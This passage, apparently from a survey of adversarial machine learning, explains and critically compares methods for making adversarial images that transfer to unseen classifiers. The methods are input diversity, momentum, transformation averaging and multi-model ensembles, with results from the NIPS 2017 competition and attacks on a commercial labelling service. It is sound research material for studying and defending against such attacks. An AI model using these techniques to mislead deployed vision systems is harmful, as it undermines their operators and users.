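The distance d approximates how different two pictures look to a person, and the attacker measures it after the transformation, on the pictures the classifier receives. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it at each gradient step from a new random sample of transformations. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 rendered views at a time, at least eight of them new at each step.

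They tested white-box attacks on Inception v3 with both digital images and 3D-printed objects. They chose a random target class for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested every adversarial image under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the network predicted the target class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surface patterns and photographed each from varied viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100.

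Software libraries usually implement EOT as a plain average. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), for instance, a wrapper around the classifier averages its predictions and gradients over a set number of random transformations. DI-FGSM uses one random transformation per step, without averaging. Xie and colleagues list this among the differences between the two methods, along with their own focus on black-box attacks and overfitting.

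DI-FGSM is mathematically closer to EOT than it looks, because the gradient on one random copy equals the gradient of the average loss plus random error. Over many small steps proportional to the gradient, these errors would mostly cancel. But DI-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which can change the result. Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel value is +3 on a quarter of the copies and −0.5 on the rest. The average is +0.375, so EOT would raise the value, while DI-FGSM would lower it at about three steps out of four.

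Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An attacker with a fixed ε can't enlarge the perturbation, which may be one reason such mild resizing works well. Xie and colleagues tried other transformations, including rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

### Transfer from one surrogate

Xie and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. They set ε = 15, p = 0.5 and μ = 1, and took steps of size 1. Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives 18.75 steps for ε = 15, three or four more than a pixel value needs to change by the full 15. The averages below cover attacks made on each of four ordinary surrogates and tested on the other three and on three adversarially trained models.

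| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Average of 12 ordinary pairs | Average of 12 pairs with an adversarially trained target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| DI-FGSM | 99.9% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 10.7% |
| M-DI-FGSM | 99.9% | 63.9% | 65.3% | 18.5% |

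Input diversity (DI-FGSM) more than doubled BIM's average success rate on ordinary targets and lowered success against the surrogate itself by at most about two percentage points. Momentum (MI-FGSM) helped slightly more on average, but with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DI-FGSM did better on all three ordinary targets. Against adversarially trained models, input diversity doubled BIM's very low success rate, but the result was still just below FGSM's.

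DI-FGSM's gain probably comes from better perturbation directions rather than a larger perturbation, though a larger perturbation may explain part of momentum's gain. Random transformations should make the gradient signs change more often from step to step, and each reversal undoes earlier movement instead of enlarging the perturbation.

Over all twelve ordinary pairs, M-DI-FGSM, which combines input diversity with momentum, averaged 65.3%, slightly more than the 62.7% that adding the two methods' separate gains to BIM's rate would give. The difference was larger from Inception v3 to Inception v4, where input diversity added 20.7 points and momentum added 21.8. Adding those gains would give 57.3%, but M-DI-FGSM reached 63.9%, which suggests that each method made the other more effective for that pair. In three other pairs, the combination did worse than the sum.

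Percentage points are also a questionable scale for this comparison, because a method that raises a success rate from 15% to 35% would not necessarily add 20 points to a rate of 37%. An alternative is to compare the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate). Input diversity alone multiplied BIM's odds by about 3.2, and momentum alone by about 3.3. Multiplying BIM's odds by both factors gives a predicted success rate of 64.7%, very close to the actual rate, as expected if the two methods work more or less independently.

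Input diversity also works with attacks that don't use gradient signs. Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a misleading image by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a term that penalises correct classification. They ran this attack for up to 250 iterations on 1,000 images. When images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, random transformations raised the success rate from 5.7% to 16.8%. The average over the twelve ordinary pairs rose from 9.0% to 22.5%. These rates are low, but the relative gain is about as large as for BIM.

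### Probability, number of steps and step size

To see what effect the settings have, Xie and colleagues switched to ensemble attacks, which use the gradients of several surrogates at once. They attacked six networks together and tested the resulting images on the seventh, with ε = 15 throughout.

As p, the probability of transforming the input at each step, rose from 0 to 1, success on the held-out network increased and success on the surrogates fell. Even a small p improved transfer considerably and reduced success on the surrogates only slightly. At p = 1 the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image, which is the one the surrogates have to mislabel. Xie and colleagues recommend p = 1 when the target is unlike any known network, and a moderate value when it may resemble one of the surrogates.

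As the number of steps increased from 15 to 31, with the step size fixed at 1, DI-FGSM kept improving on both the surrogates and the held-out network. M-DI-FGSM improved too, except on adversarially trained targets, where extra steps didn't help. The gap between the two attacks also narrowed.

The last experiment varied the step size α and set the number of steps to ε/α, so smaller steps meant more of them. DI-FGSM's transfer hardly changed, while M-DI-FGSM transferred better with smaller steps. More steps therefore widened the gap between the two attacks, although they had narrowed it in the earlier experiment. The likely reason is that the extra steps in the earlier experiment left room for reversals. With 31 steps of size 1, a pixel value can move the wrong way eight times and still reach the edge of its range, so DI-FGSM loses much less to reversals than it does with 15 steps. With ε/α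 steps, a pixel value reaches the edge only if every step moves it the same way, however small the steps are.

This may also help explain why resizing and padding alone produced substantial targeted transfer in Zhao and colleagues' long runs, while momentum alone did not.

### Does momentum average the random gradients?

Momentum and diverse inputs are plausibly linked, although Xie and colleagues call them "two completely different ways to alleviate the overfitting phenomenon". Momentum keeps a running sum of gradients from several random copies, including the size of each entry as well as its sign. The sign of that sum should therefore be closer to the sign of the average gradient than the sign from any single copy is. In the example with entries of +3 and −0.5, a sum over enough copies would usually be positive, and the attack would raise the value as EOT does. Momentum would then provide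 some of the averaging that DI-FGSM leaves out, with little extra computation.

This is an inference that Xie and colleagues did not test. Their step-size experiment fits it, because smaller steps put more random copies into the running sum and M-DI-FGSM was the attack that benefited. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues make the related point that transformations add variance to the gradient and that accumulating gradients over several transformed images reduces that variance, but they mean copies within one step.

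Momentum must do more than average out randomness. It still improved Wang, Yan and Wei's attack a good deal, even though that attack averages over several padded and resized copies at every step, which should already remove much of the randomness. Repeating their test with one, five, 20 and 100 copies per step would be informative. If momentum mainly averages random draws, its benefit should shrink as the number of copies grows.

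### The wider-region hypothesis

Xie and colleagues suggested an explanation for why input diversity works, which they called a hypothesis and planned to test later. Their argument has three premises:

1. An attack on randomly transformed copies produces images that still mislead the surrogate after a small transformation.
2. An image with this property lies in a relatively wide region of images that mislead the surrogate.
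3. Networks trained on the same photographs have decision boundaries with a similar structure, so a wide region for one network is more likely to overlap with such a region for another.

Athalye and colleagues made images that misled the network under nearly all of the transformations tested, which supports the first premise. However, they optimised the images for this purpose, while a DI-FGSM run uses only nine or ten random copies, so its images are probably less robust.

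The second premise depends on what "wide" means. Near a sharp edge in a photograph, a shift of one pixel can change a pixel value by 100 or more, far outside a budget of 15. An adversarial image that still works after being shifted or enlarged therefore misleads the surrogate at many scattered points, some of them far away in pixel values, but this tells us little about the images immediately around it. The region is wide along the directions of shifting and resizing but may be narrow in others, unlike the flat maxima that RAP and PGN look for.

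Surviving a shift could also help in a more specific way. Convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution in stages, at fixed positions on the pixel grid. A perturbation could depend on how its details line up with the surrogate's grid, and another network may sample the image differently. Placing the image at random positions would penalise that dependence. This would explain the benefit without assuming anything about the width of regions, but it is also a conjecture.

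The third premise is the hardest to check. Xie and colleagues support it by pointing out that different networks make similar mistakes on the same adversarial image. If shared training photographs cause these similar mistakes, input diversity should help less when the target was trained on different photographs. Their experiments on ImageNet networks couldn't show this.

### Smoother gradients

In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) propose another explanation, close to Wu and Zhu's account of noisy gradients. They argue that averaging over transformed copies smooths the surrogate's gradient and so reduces the influence of its peculiarities.

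They prove this for random noise. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the attacker averages the gradient over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then the averaged gradient can't change faster than

$$\frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance, so more noise makes it smoother. (Yun and colleagues print σ² in place of σ, but the integral in their proof gives σ.) They extend the result to other kinds of added noise whose distribution has no sharp changes. Resizing and padding don't add noise of this kind, and they acknowledge that they can't confirm the theorem's conditions for every transformation they use.

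Yun and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients in various attacks on Inception v3. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. But averaging over more copies also makes gradients steadier, so this trend could partly reflect the amount of computation. When an attack with Gaussian noise and one with 33 different transformations used the same number of copies, the noise attack had steadier gradients but transferred worse. They conclude that factors besides smoothness may matter.

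Smoothing also explains DI-FGSM poorly. The attack computes each step's gradient on a single randomly transformed copy of the input, which makes the gradient more erratic, so any smoothing has to come from adding up the steps. Yet even without momentum, DI-FGSM more than doubled BIM's transfer.

### Shifts, brightness and blocks

Later attacks keep the idea and change the transformation. The translation-invariant method (TIM) averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. To avoid computing them all, it takes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, as *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* describes. Let S_ij shift an image by i pixels across and j pixels down, with weights w_ij that form a kernel W. The approximation is

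$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla J(S_{ij}(x))\right) \;\approx\; W * \nabla J(x)$$

where the star stands for blurring. It holds if the gradient at a shifted image is nearly the same, at each position in the frame, as the gradient at the unshifted image. A network that responded identically to shifted images wouldn't have this property. Its gradient would move along with the picture, every term on the left would equal ∇J(x), and the average would involve no blur at all. The name is therefore somewhat misleading, and in practice the method favours perturbations that vary slowly across the image. Wang and colleagues note that it performs well against defended models. This makes sense if those defences remove or ignore fine detail.

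The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages gradients over five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so "scale" here refers to brightness rather than image size. By the chain rule, each copy's gradient with respect to the original image is multiplied by the same factor. If the gradients at the five copies are otherwise about the same size, the unaltered image contributes just over half of the total (1/1.9375) and the darkest copy about 3%. Admix adds an image from another class, usually at 20% strength, before applying the same scaling.

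Block-wise attacks transform parts of the image separately. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) explains that a change to the whole image may leave the network relying on the same parts of it. One such attack, block shuffle and rotation, cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. The structure invariant attack (SIA) leaves the blocks in place and applies a different random transformation to each. DeCoWA bends the image elastically, which distorts local details by different amounts.

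Wang and colleagues conclude that local transformations work better than global ones. Working in blocks isn't enough to ensure a large gain, though. In their tests, an attack that hides one block at a time raised MI-FGSM's average success rate by less than four percentage points.

### Which transformations help

Yun and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 46 transformations originally developed for training. They tested ten of these on their own, and none was competitive with existing attacks. They then added single transformations to an attack that already combined momentum, diverse inputs, brightness scaling and translation. The table shows some of the average success rates on eleven other ImageNet models, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16.

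| Added transformation | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.8% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 87.0% |
| Random changes of colour, contrast and brightness | 85.9% |
| Small rectangles replaced with random pixels | 84.9% |
| Sharpening | 80.1% |
| Repainting in the style of a Picasso self-portrait | 73.5% |
| Part of another photograph pasted over the image | 54.0% |

Removing the colour, the simplest change, helped most. The greyscale attack used ten copies per step instead of five, but that probably doesn't explain its gain, because Yun and colleagues found that extra copies barely improved the existing attacks. The pasted photograph could cover up to half of the image, which may be why it did so much damage. Even Admix's faint overlay didn't help here, giving 80.6% when it replaced plain brightness scaling.

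They next tried all 128 combinations of seven selected transformations or groups of transformations. Adding another one preserved or improved transfer, with a few exceptions involving sharpening and repainting. The best combination left out only repainting. Through a wider search, they chose a set of 33 transformations, which needed 165 copies per step. Averaged over all their surrogates, the resulting attack misled ordinary targets 92.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier attack. They had used several of the same networks to choose the set, so this lead may be somewhat inflated. A sample of 30 copies per step did roughly as well in about a seventh of the time.

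How the attacker combines transformations matters more than which ones they use. Yun and colleagues applied each transformation to its own copy of the image and averaged the gradients, which gave an average success rate of 88.9%. When they applied the same transformations one after another to a single copy, success fell to 26.1%. Inception v3 correctly classified 82.4% of the clean images after separate transformations, but 21.0% after successive ones. Varying the input seems to help only while the surrogate can still recognise the object. Once it can't, the loss is already high before the attack perturbs the image, and the gradient depends little on the features that identify the object.

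*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the surrogate combined with each transformation as a separate model, so attacking many transformed copies of an image resembles attacking many models. These models all have the same weights, and Liu and colleagues argue that the useful differences between them arise in the first layers. Two copies that look different but produce nearly the same response in those layers will give redundant gradients. The responses must also differ in ways that matter to other networks.

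To measure this, they made 21 transformed copies of each of 1,000 images and recorded the responses in an early layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each network they calculated how much the responses to every pair of copies differed, and then compared the two sets of differences. A small gap or a high correlation means both networks respond to the transformations in a similar pattern. Their own attack, FRO, stretches and shrinks strips of the image and then tilts the whole picture in perspective. OPS is an earlier attack that combines many transformations with random perturbations. The last column gives the success rate on ViT-B/16 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

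| Attack | Gap | Correlation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRO | 0.055 | 0.917 | 69.1% |
| SIA | 0.116 | 0.802 | 47.0% |
| OPS | 0.126 | 0.928 | 58.3% |
| DeCoWA | 0.193 | 0.870 | 53.7% |

FRO has the smallest gap and transfers best, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument. But of the other three, SIA has the smallest gap and transfers worst. Ranking by correlation puts those three in the right order but places FRO below OPS. Liu and colleagues tested two more attacks, but their tables give conflicting results for how well those transferred. Neither measure yet reliably predicts which transformations will work, and Liu and colleagues say that similar responses are not sufficient for transfer.

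Their experiments also show how much the gap between two attacks can depend on the number of copies. With ten copies per step, SIA misled CaiT, another vision transformer, 54.0% of the time and OPS 55.0%. With 101 copies, the rates were 66.2% for SIA and 82.6% for OPS, perhaps because SIA's additional copies were more redundant.

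## Attacking several models at once

The attacks described so far compute their gradients on one surrogate and vary the image or the path it takes. An ensemble attack instead combines several surrogates at each step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They hypothesized that an image that misleads several models is more likely to mislead another.

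A made-up example shows why it is plausible that a perturbation that misleads several models is more likely to mislead another. Suppose a fifth of all perturbations depend on something that most models have in common, and each of these has an 80% chance of misleading any given model. The rest depend on peculiarities of particular models and have a 10% chance. A perturbation that has misled one model has a 57% chance of misleading the next. If it has misled three models, the chance is 79%, because a perturbation that depends on peculiarities would rarely succeed three times.

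The calculation assumes that the models' accidents are independent. If the three surrogates have the same architecture or training recipe, one shared accident may explain all three successes, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 57%. The calculation also assumes that the perturbation wasn't made to fool these particular models. An ensemble attack fits 150,528 pixel values to its surrogates, so it may exploit a separate accident in each. The only way to find out is to test the image on a model the attack didn't use.

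### Four surrogates and a chosen class

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets, a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet, and 100 ImageNet images that all five networks labelled correctly. They held out each network in turn, attacked the other four together, and tested the resulting images on the held-out one. For targeted attacks, they chose target classes with meanings far from the correct ones. The table compares using four surrogates with using the best single surrogate for each held-out network.

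| Held-out model | Untargeted, best single | Untargeted, four | Targeted, best single | Targeted, four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

These were the first targeted attacks to transfer at a substantial rate, but their perturbations were large. The typical change per pixel value (the root mean square) was about 23 steps for a single surrogate, 17 for the untargeted ensemble attack and 30 for the targeted one. An attack with ε = 16 can't change any pixel value by more than 16 steps. Larger perturbations don't explain the improvement in targeted transfer, since Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they increased the distortion with a single surrogate.

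The held-out ResNets were easier to push to the chosen class than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative among theirs. GoogLeNet's 11% success rate doesn't seem to come from general resistance, since it was the easiest of the five to mislead with untargeted images from single surrogates. Part of the success on the ResNets may therefore come from transfer between models of the same family.

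The same images also worked to some extent on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data the attackers didn't know. Liu and colleagues judged that 18% of the targeted images made with four surrogates received labels close to the chosen class, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

### Fusing logits, probabilities or losses

An attacker with M surrogates has to turn their outputs into one loss. Let z⁽ᵐ⁾ be the logits of surrogate m, p⁽ᵐ⁾ its probabilities, and w_m its weight, with the weights adding up to one. The three usual rules differ only in where they take the average:

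$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_m w_m \log p^{(m)}_y$$

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_m w_m\, p^{(m)}_y$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_m w_m\, z^{(m)}\Big)_y$$

Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging logits.

Even with equal weights w_m, the rules give the surrogates very different influence on the image. Take two surrogates, A and B, and only two classes. Suppose the gap between the correct and the wrong logit is equally sensitive to the image in both models. Each surrogate's share of the combined gradient is then proportional to 1 − p under loss fusion and to p(1 − p) under probability fusion, where p is its probability for the correct class. Under logit fusion the share is fixed. Let A hold out at p = 0.99 while the attack gradually wins B over:

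| B's probability for the correct class | A's share, losses | A's share, probabilities | A's share, logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 91% | 50% |

Loss fusion attacks B almost exclusively, even long after B has started to mislabel the image. Probability fusion shifts to A only once B gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. Logit fusion attacks both models throughout, but it gives twice the influence to a model whose logits are twice as large.

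With more than two classes, logit fusion also pushes every surrogate towards the same wrong labels, those with the highest average logits. The other two rules push each surrogate towards the wrong labels to which it assigns the highest probability.

In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the chosen class, which the attacker wants to raise, so loss fusion and probability fusion compare differently. If A gives the chosen class 0.001 and B gives it 0.5, A's share is 67% under loss fusion but only 0.4% under probability fusion. Probability fusion therefore tends to give little weight to the surrogates furthest from the goal. This may be why Liu and colleagues' targeted images didn't always work even on the surrogates used to make them. VGG-16 predicted the chosen class for 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was a surrogate, but the other surrogates did so for only 63% to 90%.

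### Tests on held-out models

Dong and colleagues compared the three rules on their four ordinary ImageNet networks, with three as surrogates and one held out. The budget was ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. With Inception v3 held out and logit fusion, BIM reached 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. The averages over all four held-out networks were:

| Fusion | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
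| Logits | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Probabilities | 37.4% | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| Losses | 36.9% | 49.8% | 72.6% |

Logit fusion did best for every attack on every held-out network, but the choice of fusion rule matters less than the number of surrogates. An attacker who knew the best single surrogate for each target would have averaged 27.0% with BIM and 59.4% with MI-FGSM, well below the worst ensemble result for each attack. Three surrogates require three times as many gradients per step, but computation alone can't explain the gain, since BIM on one surrogate got worse with more steps in Dong's experiments.

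They then held out each of the three adversarially trained networks in turn and attacked the remaining six models together for 20 steps. MI-FGSM succeeded 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, BIM 9.9% to 18.7% and FGSM 6.4% to 15.4%. The highest rate for MI-FGSM with a single ordinary surrogate had been 26.1%. The six surrogates always included the other two adversarially trained networks, so the improvement may come from using more surrogates, from using some trained in the same way as the target, or both.

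The success rates with momentum on these targets rose to between 56.4% and 66.5% under Dong's limit on Euclidean length, which allows large changes in a few places.

Targeted attacks remained weak. At ε = 48, three times the usual budget, MI-FGSM made held-out ordinary networks predict the chosen class 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, and adversarially trained ones less than 1% of the time. These runs stopped after 20 steps, and longer runs by Zhao and colleagues suggest that is too few.

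Xie and colleagues' six-surrogate attacks, at ε = 15, had these average success rates on the held-out networks:

| Attack | Four ordinary targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| DI-FGSM | 63.4% | 33.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 64.4% | 21.6% |
| M-DI-FGSM | 78.2% | 42.8% |

Against adversarially trained targets, input diversity helps more than momentum when the attack uses six surrogates, although momentum helped more with one. Varying the inputs and varying the models evidently don't replace each other, because random resizing still adds a great deal when the attack averages over six models.

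MI-FGSM's 21.6% is well below the 33.7% average of Dong's figures for the same three targets and sets of surrogates. The budgets differ by only one step on the 0 to 255 scale, but the images and step sizes also differ. Ten-point gaps between papers should therefore carry little weight.

### More surrogates, worse transfer

On ordinary targets, MI-FGSM averaged 64.4% in Xie's experiment and 78.8% in Dong's, even though Xie's ensembles contained the same three ordinary surrogates as Dong's plus three adversarially trained ones. Xie's rates with a single surrogate were also lower, which accounts for much of the gap. BIM also gained less from using an ensemble in Xie's experiment, 19 points compared with about 34 in Dong's.

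Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, include a more direct test by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, one of the competitors. He used a modified Carlini-Wagner attack with changes of at most 16 and held out Inception v4:

| Surrogates | Inception v4 mislabels |
| --- | --- |
| Inception v3 alone | 42.5% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 80.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | 21.9% |
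| Five ordinary and four adversarially trained networks | 62.5% |

Images made with four adversarially trained surrogates misled those surrogates 94% to 100% of the time, but transferred only half as well as images made with one ordinary network. Images made with nine mixed surrogates transferred worse than those made with seven ordinary ones. The rates are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a sample of about 160 images, but the differences are too large to be noise. The four adversarially trained networks have similar architectures and training recipes, so misleading all of them is weak evidence that an image will mislead a normally trained network. In the mixed ensemble, they also use part of a fixed budget.

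Shared architecture could cause the same problem. The images Wu and Zhu made by attacking one VGG model transferred well to the other VGG but poorly to other model families, and an attack on an ensemble of VGGs would probably exploit the same weaknesses.

One response is to choose surrogates that differ from each other. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which attacks object detectors, starts with the two models whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any model already chosen is lowest. Gradient similarity may be a poor guide for classifiers, because Liu and colleagues found values close to zero for every pair of their networks, including the three ResNets. Berdibekov's results also suggest that a surrogate unlike the others may not be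 useful if the target is nothing like it.

### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised the competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 new images they had kept secret. They divided the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences. The organisers clipped its images to the budget and ran every defence on them. An attack's score was the share of these trials in which it succeeded.

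There were 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. A team from Tsinghua University that included Dong won all three tracks. Its untargeted entry was MI-FGSM with ten steps and μ = 1, using eight surrogates fused in logits. Four were ordinary networks and four were adversarially trained. Seven had equal weight, and an older adversarially trained Inception v3 had a quarter of that. (The organisers' report lists ResNet-101 among the surrogates, while Dong's paper lists ResNet-152.)

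| Untargeted attack | Average success | Success on its hardest defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua team, MI-FGSM | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia Huang | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| FGSM, the best official baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The second-placed attack, by Huang, came within half a point of the winner without using momentum. It took repeated gradient-sign steps against seven surrogates and averaged each model's gradient over small random distortions of the image, similar to the input diversity method that Xie and colleagues published the following year. On its hardest defence, Huang's attack did much better than the winner. The competition is therefore good evidence that ensemble attacks work on unfamiliar defences, but it doesn't show that momentum is the best addition to them.

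The targeted result is even less informative about transfer. The Tsinghua team won with 40.2%, but reported that targeted examples had not transferred in its own tests. It therefore attacked a few widely used public networks, presumably hoping that the defences would contain them. For this track it also replaced the sign with a finer rule, dividing each gradient by its standard deviation and rounding the running sum to a whole number from −2 to 2. Every targeted attack scored zero on at least one defence.

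Another competing team found that loss fusion beat probability fusion for targeted attacks at any given number of steps, as expected from the two-model example. The team also proposed dropping a surrogate from the average at any step where its loss is already small enough, so that the attack uses its budget on the models it has not yet fooled.

Many defences contained public networks. The best official baseline was one of Dong's adversarially trained targets, the Inception-ResNet v2 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). It averaged 77.3% accuracy against all attacks. The second-placed defence, by Xie and colleagues, used the same network but randomly resized and padded each image first, then averaged 30 predictions, which raised the score to 92.4%.

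The Tsinghua team's defence, which used a denoising network to remove perturbations before classifying the image, averaged 95.3% accuracy. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained it on 14 kinds of attack at ε = 16. Most were iterative attacks on ensembles, the type that did best in the competition. The defence's accuracy against one submitted attack was still only 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th.

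### 73.0% against 66.4%

Xie and colleagues later rebuilt the top three defences and compared M-DI-FGSM with the winning MI-FGSM attack, using the winner's eight surrogates and weights. They report average success rates of 73.0% for M-DI-FGSM and 66.4% for MI-FGSM, but three of the six targets in those averages are official baselines that were also among the surrogates.

| Target | MI-FGSM | M-DI-FGSM |
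| --- | --- | --- |
| First-placed defence (denoiser) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Second-placed defence (random resizing and padding) | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Third-placed defence (several image transformations) | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| **Average of the three defences** | **35.7%** | **51.4%** |
| Average of the three surrogates | 97.1% | 94.5% |

On the actual defences, the advantage was 15.7 points, and M-DI-FGSM still failed about half the time. The published average therefore understates the improvement and makes both attacks look much stronger than they were.

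The second-placed defence is also a special case, because its network was one of the surrogates and its random resizing and padding are nearly the same as the attack's. M-DI-FGSM was therefore close to a white-box attack on it, and made its largest gain there, 24 points. Without that defence, the averages are 42.2% and 30.8%. M-DI-FGSM still gained 18 points against the third-placed defence, which uses JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, so input diversity also helps against transformations other than its own. Against the denoiser, DI-FGSM without momentum reached 22.7%, slightly better than M-DI-FGSM.

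*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) also includes the surrogates in its averages. One of its attacks, MI-FGSM combined with input transformations, has an average success rate of 94.8% over seven models, including the four surrogates. On the three held-out models, all adversarially trained, the average is 89.3%. That is still well above the 23% to 40% in Dong's first experiments, and it required only ordinary surrogates. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) had already reached an average of 82% on eight defences with four ordinary surrogates, by combining momentum, diverse inputs and a blurred gradient.

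### From one surrogate to 64

Most ensemble attacks use fewer than ten surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the 2016 one, collected 64 ImageNet models and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They ran targeted attacks at ε = 8 on 100 images with five chosen classes, and tested them on seven models from families that they had tried to keep out of the ensemble. The success rate closely followed

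$$\text{success rate} = a \log M + C$$

where M is the number of surrogates and a and C depend on the target and the chosen class. Every doubling of M adds the same number of percentage points. If one doubling adds eight points, going from one surrogate to 64 adds 48, but the next eight points require another 64 models. The formula must also break down eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks they had to reduce the budget to ε = 2 to see the trend at all, since success otherwise quickly reached that ceiling.

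With small ensembles, the results depended heavily on which models happened to be included. Larger ensembles of ordinary models also worked better against defences, with reported gains of over 20% against adversarially trained models and over 70% against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, apparently in percentage points. The perturbations also looked more like the chosen class as the ensemble grew, as one would expect if averaging removes details specific to each surrogate.

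These results come from an attack designed to find images where the surrogates' losses are flat and their best points lie close together. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but by less, and its results didn't follow the straight line. Chuan Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflict between gradients, which made the average gradient shrink towards zero as they added models. The shrinking itself shouldn't affect MI-FGSM, which depends on the gradient's direction. But if 30 gradients of equal length are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine similarity of only 1/√30, or 0.18, with each of them, so a step along it makes little progress against any one model.

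*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also found that targeted attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates rose from 4 to 10 to 20, although its attack queries the target model. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning the surrogates also made ensemble attacks more effective.

### A sampling argument

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the surrogates as a sample from a population of models that also contains the target. Let L(x') be the average loss of an image over the whole population and L_M(x') its average over the M surrogates. The attacker wants the permitted image x\* with the highest L but can only look for the image x̂ with the highest L_M. If the two averages never differ by more than Δ for any image, then

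$$L(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; L_M(\hat{x}) - \Delta \;\ge\; L_M(x^*) - \Delta \;\ge\; L(x^*) - 2\Delta$$

The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest surrogate loss. The attacker's image is therefore at most 2Δ worse than the best possible one. More surrogates usually make Δ smaller, and part of Yao and colleagues' bound falls in proportion to 1/√M. The bound grows with the size of the networks' weights, so they recommend simpler surrogates when an attack overfits.

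They also argue for diverse surrogates, using a standard identity for squared error. If f is a model's output and y is the correct label, coded as 1 or −1, then the average of (f − y)² over the population equals

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where f̄ is the average output. The first term is high if the models are wrong on average, and the second if they disagree. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should want both, though they note a trade-off between them.

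However, a higher average loss doesn't always mean that more models are misled. Suppose y = 1 and a negative output is a mistake. An image that gets −0.5 from both of two models misleads both, with an average loss of 2.25. An image that gets −1.5 from one and 0.5 from the other has the same average output, and the disagreement raises the average loss to 3.25, but it misleads only one model. The identity therefore isn't a good reason to seek disagreement for its own sake. The sampling argument is a better reason to use diverse surrogates, because a varied set is more likely to represent the population the target comes from.

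That argument assumes that the surrogates and the target belong to one population. Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public ImageNet models aren't independent random draws, and they treat their convergence theorems only as a sign that more surrogates should help. Berdibekov's four adversarially trained surrogates violated the assumption more severely. Adding more networks of that kind would have improved the estimate of the average loss over adversarially trained models, but that was the wrong average for attacking Inception v4.

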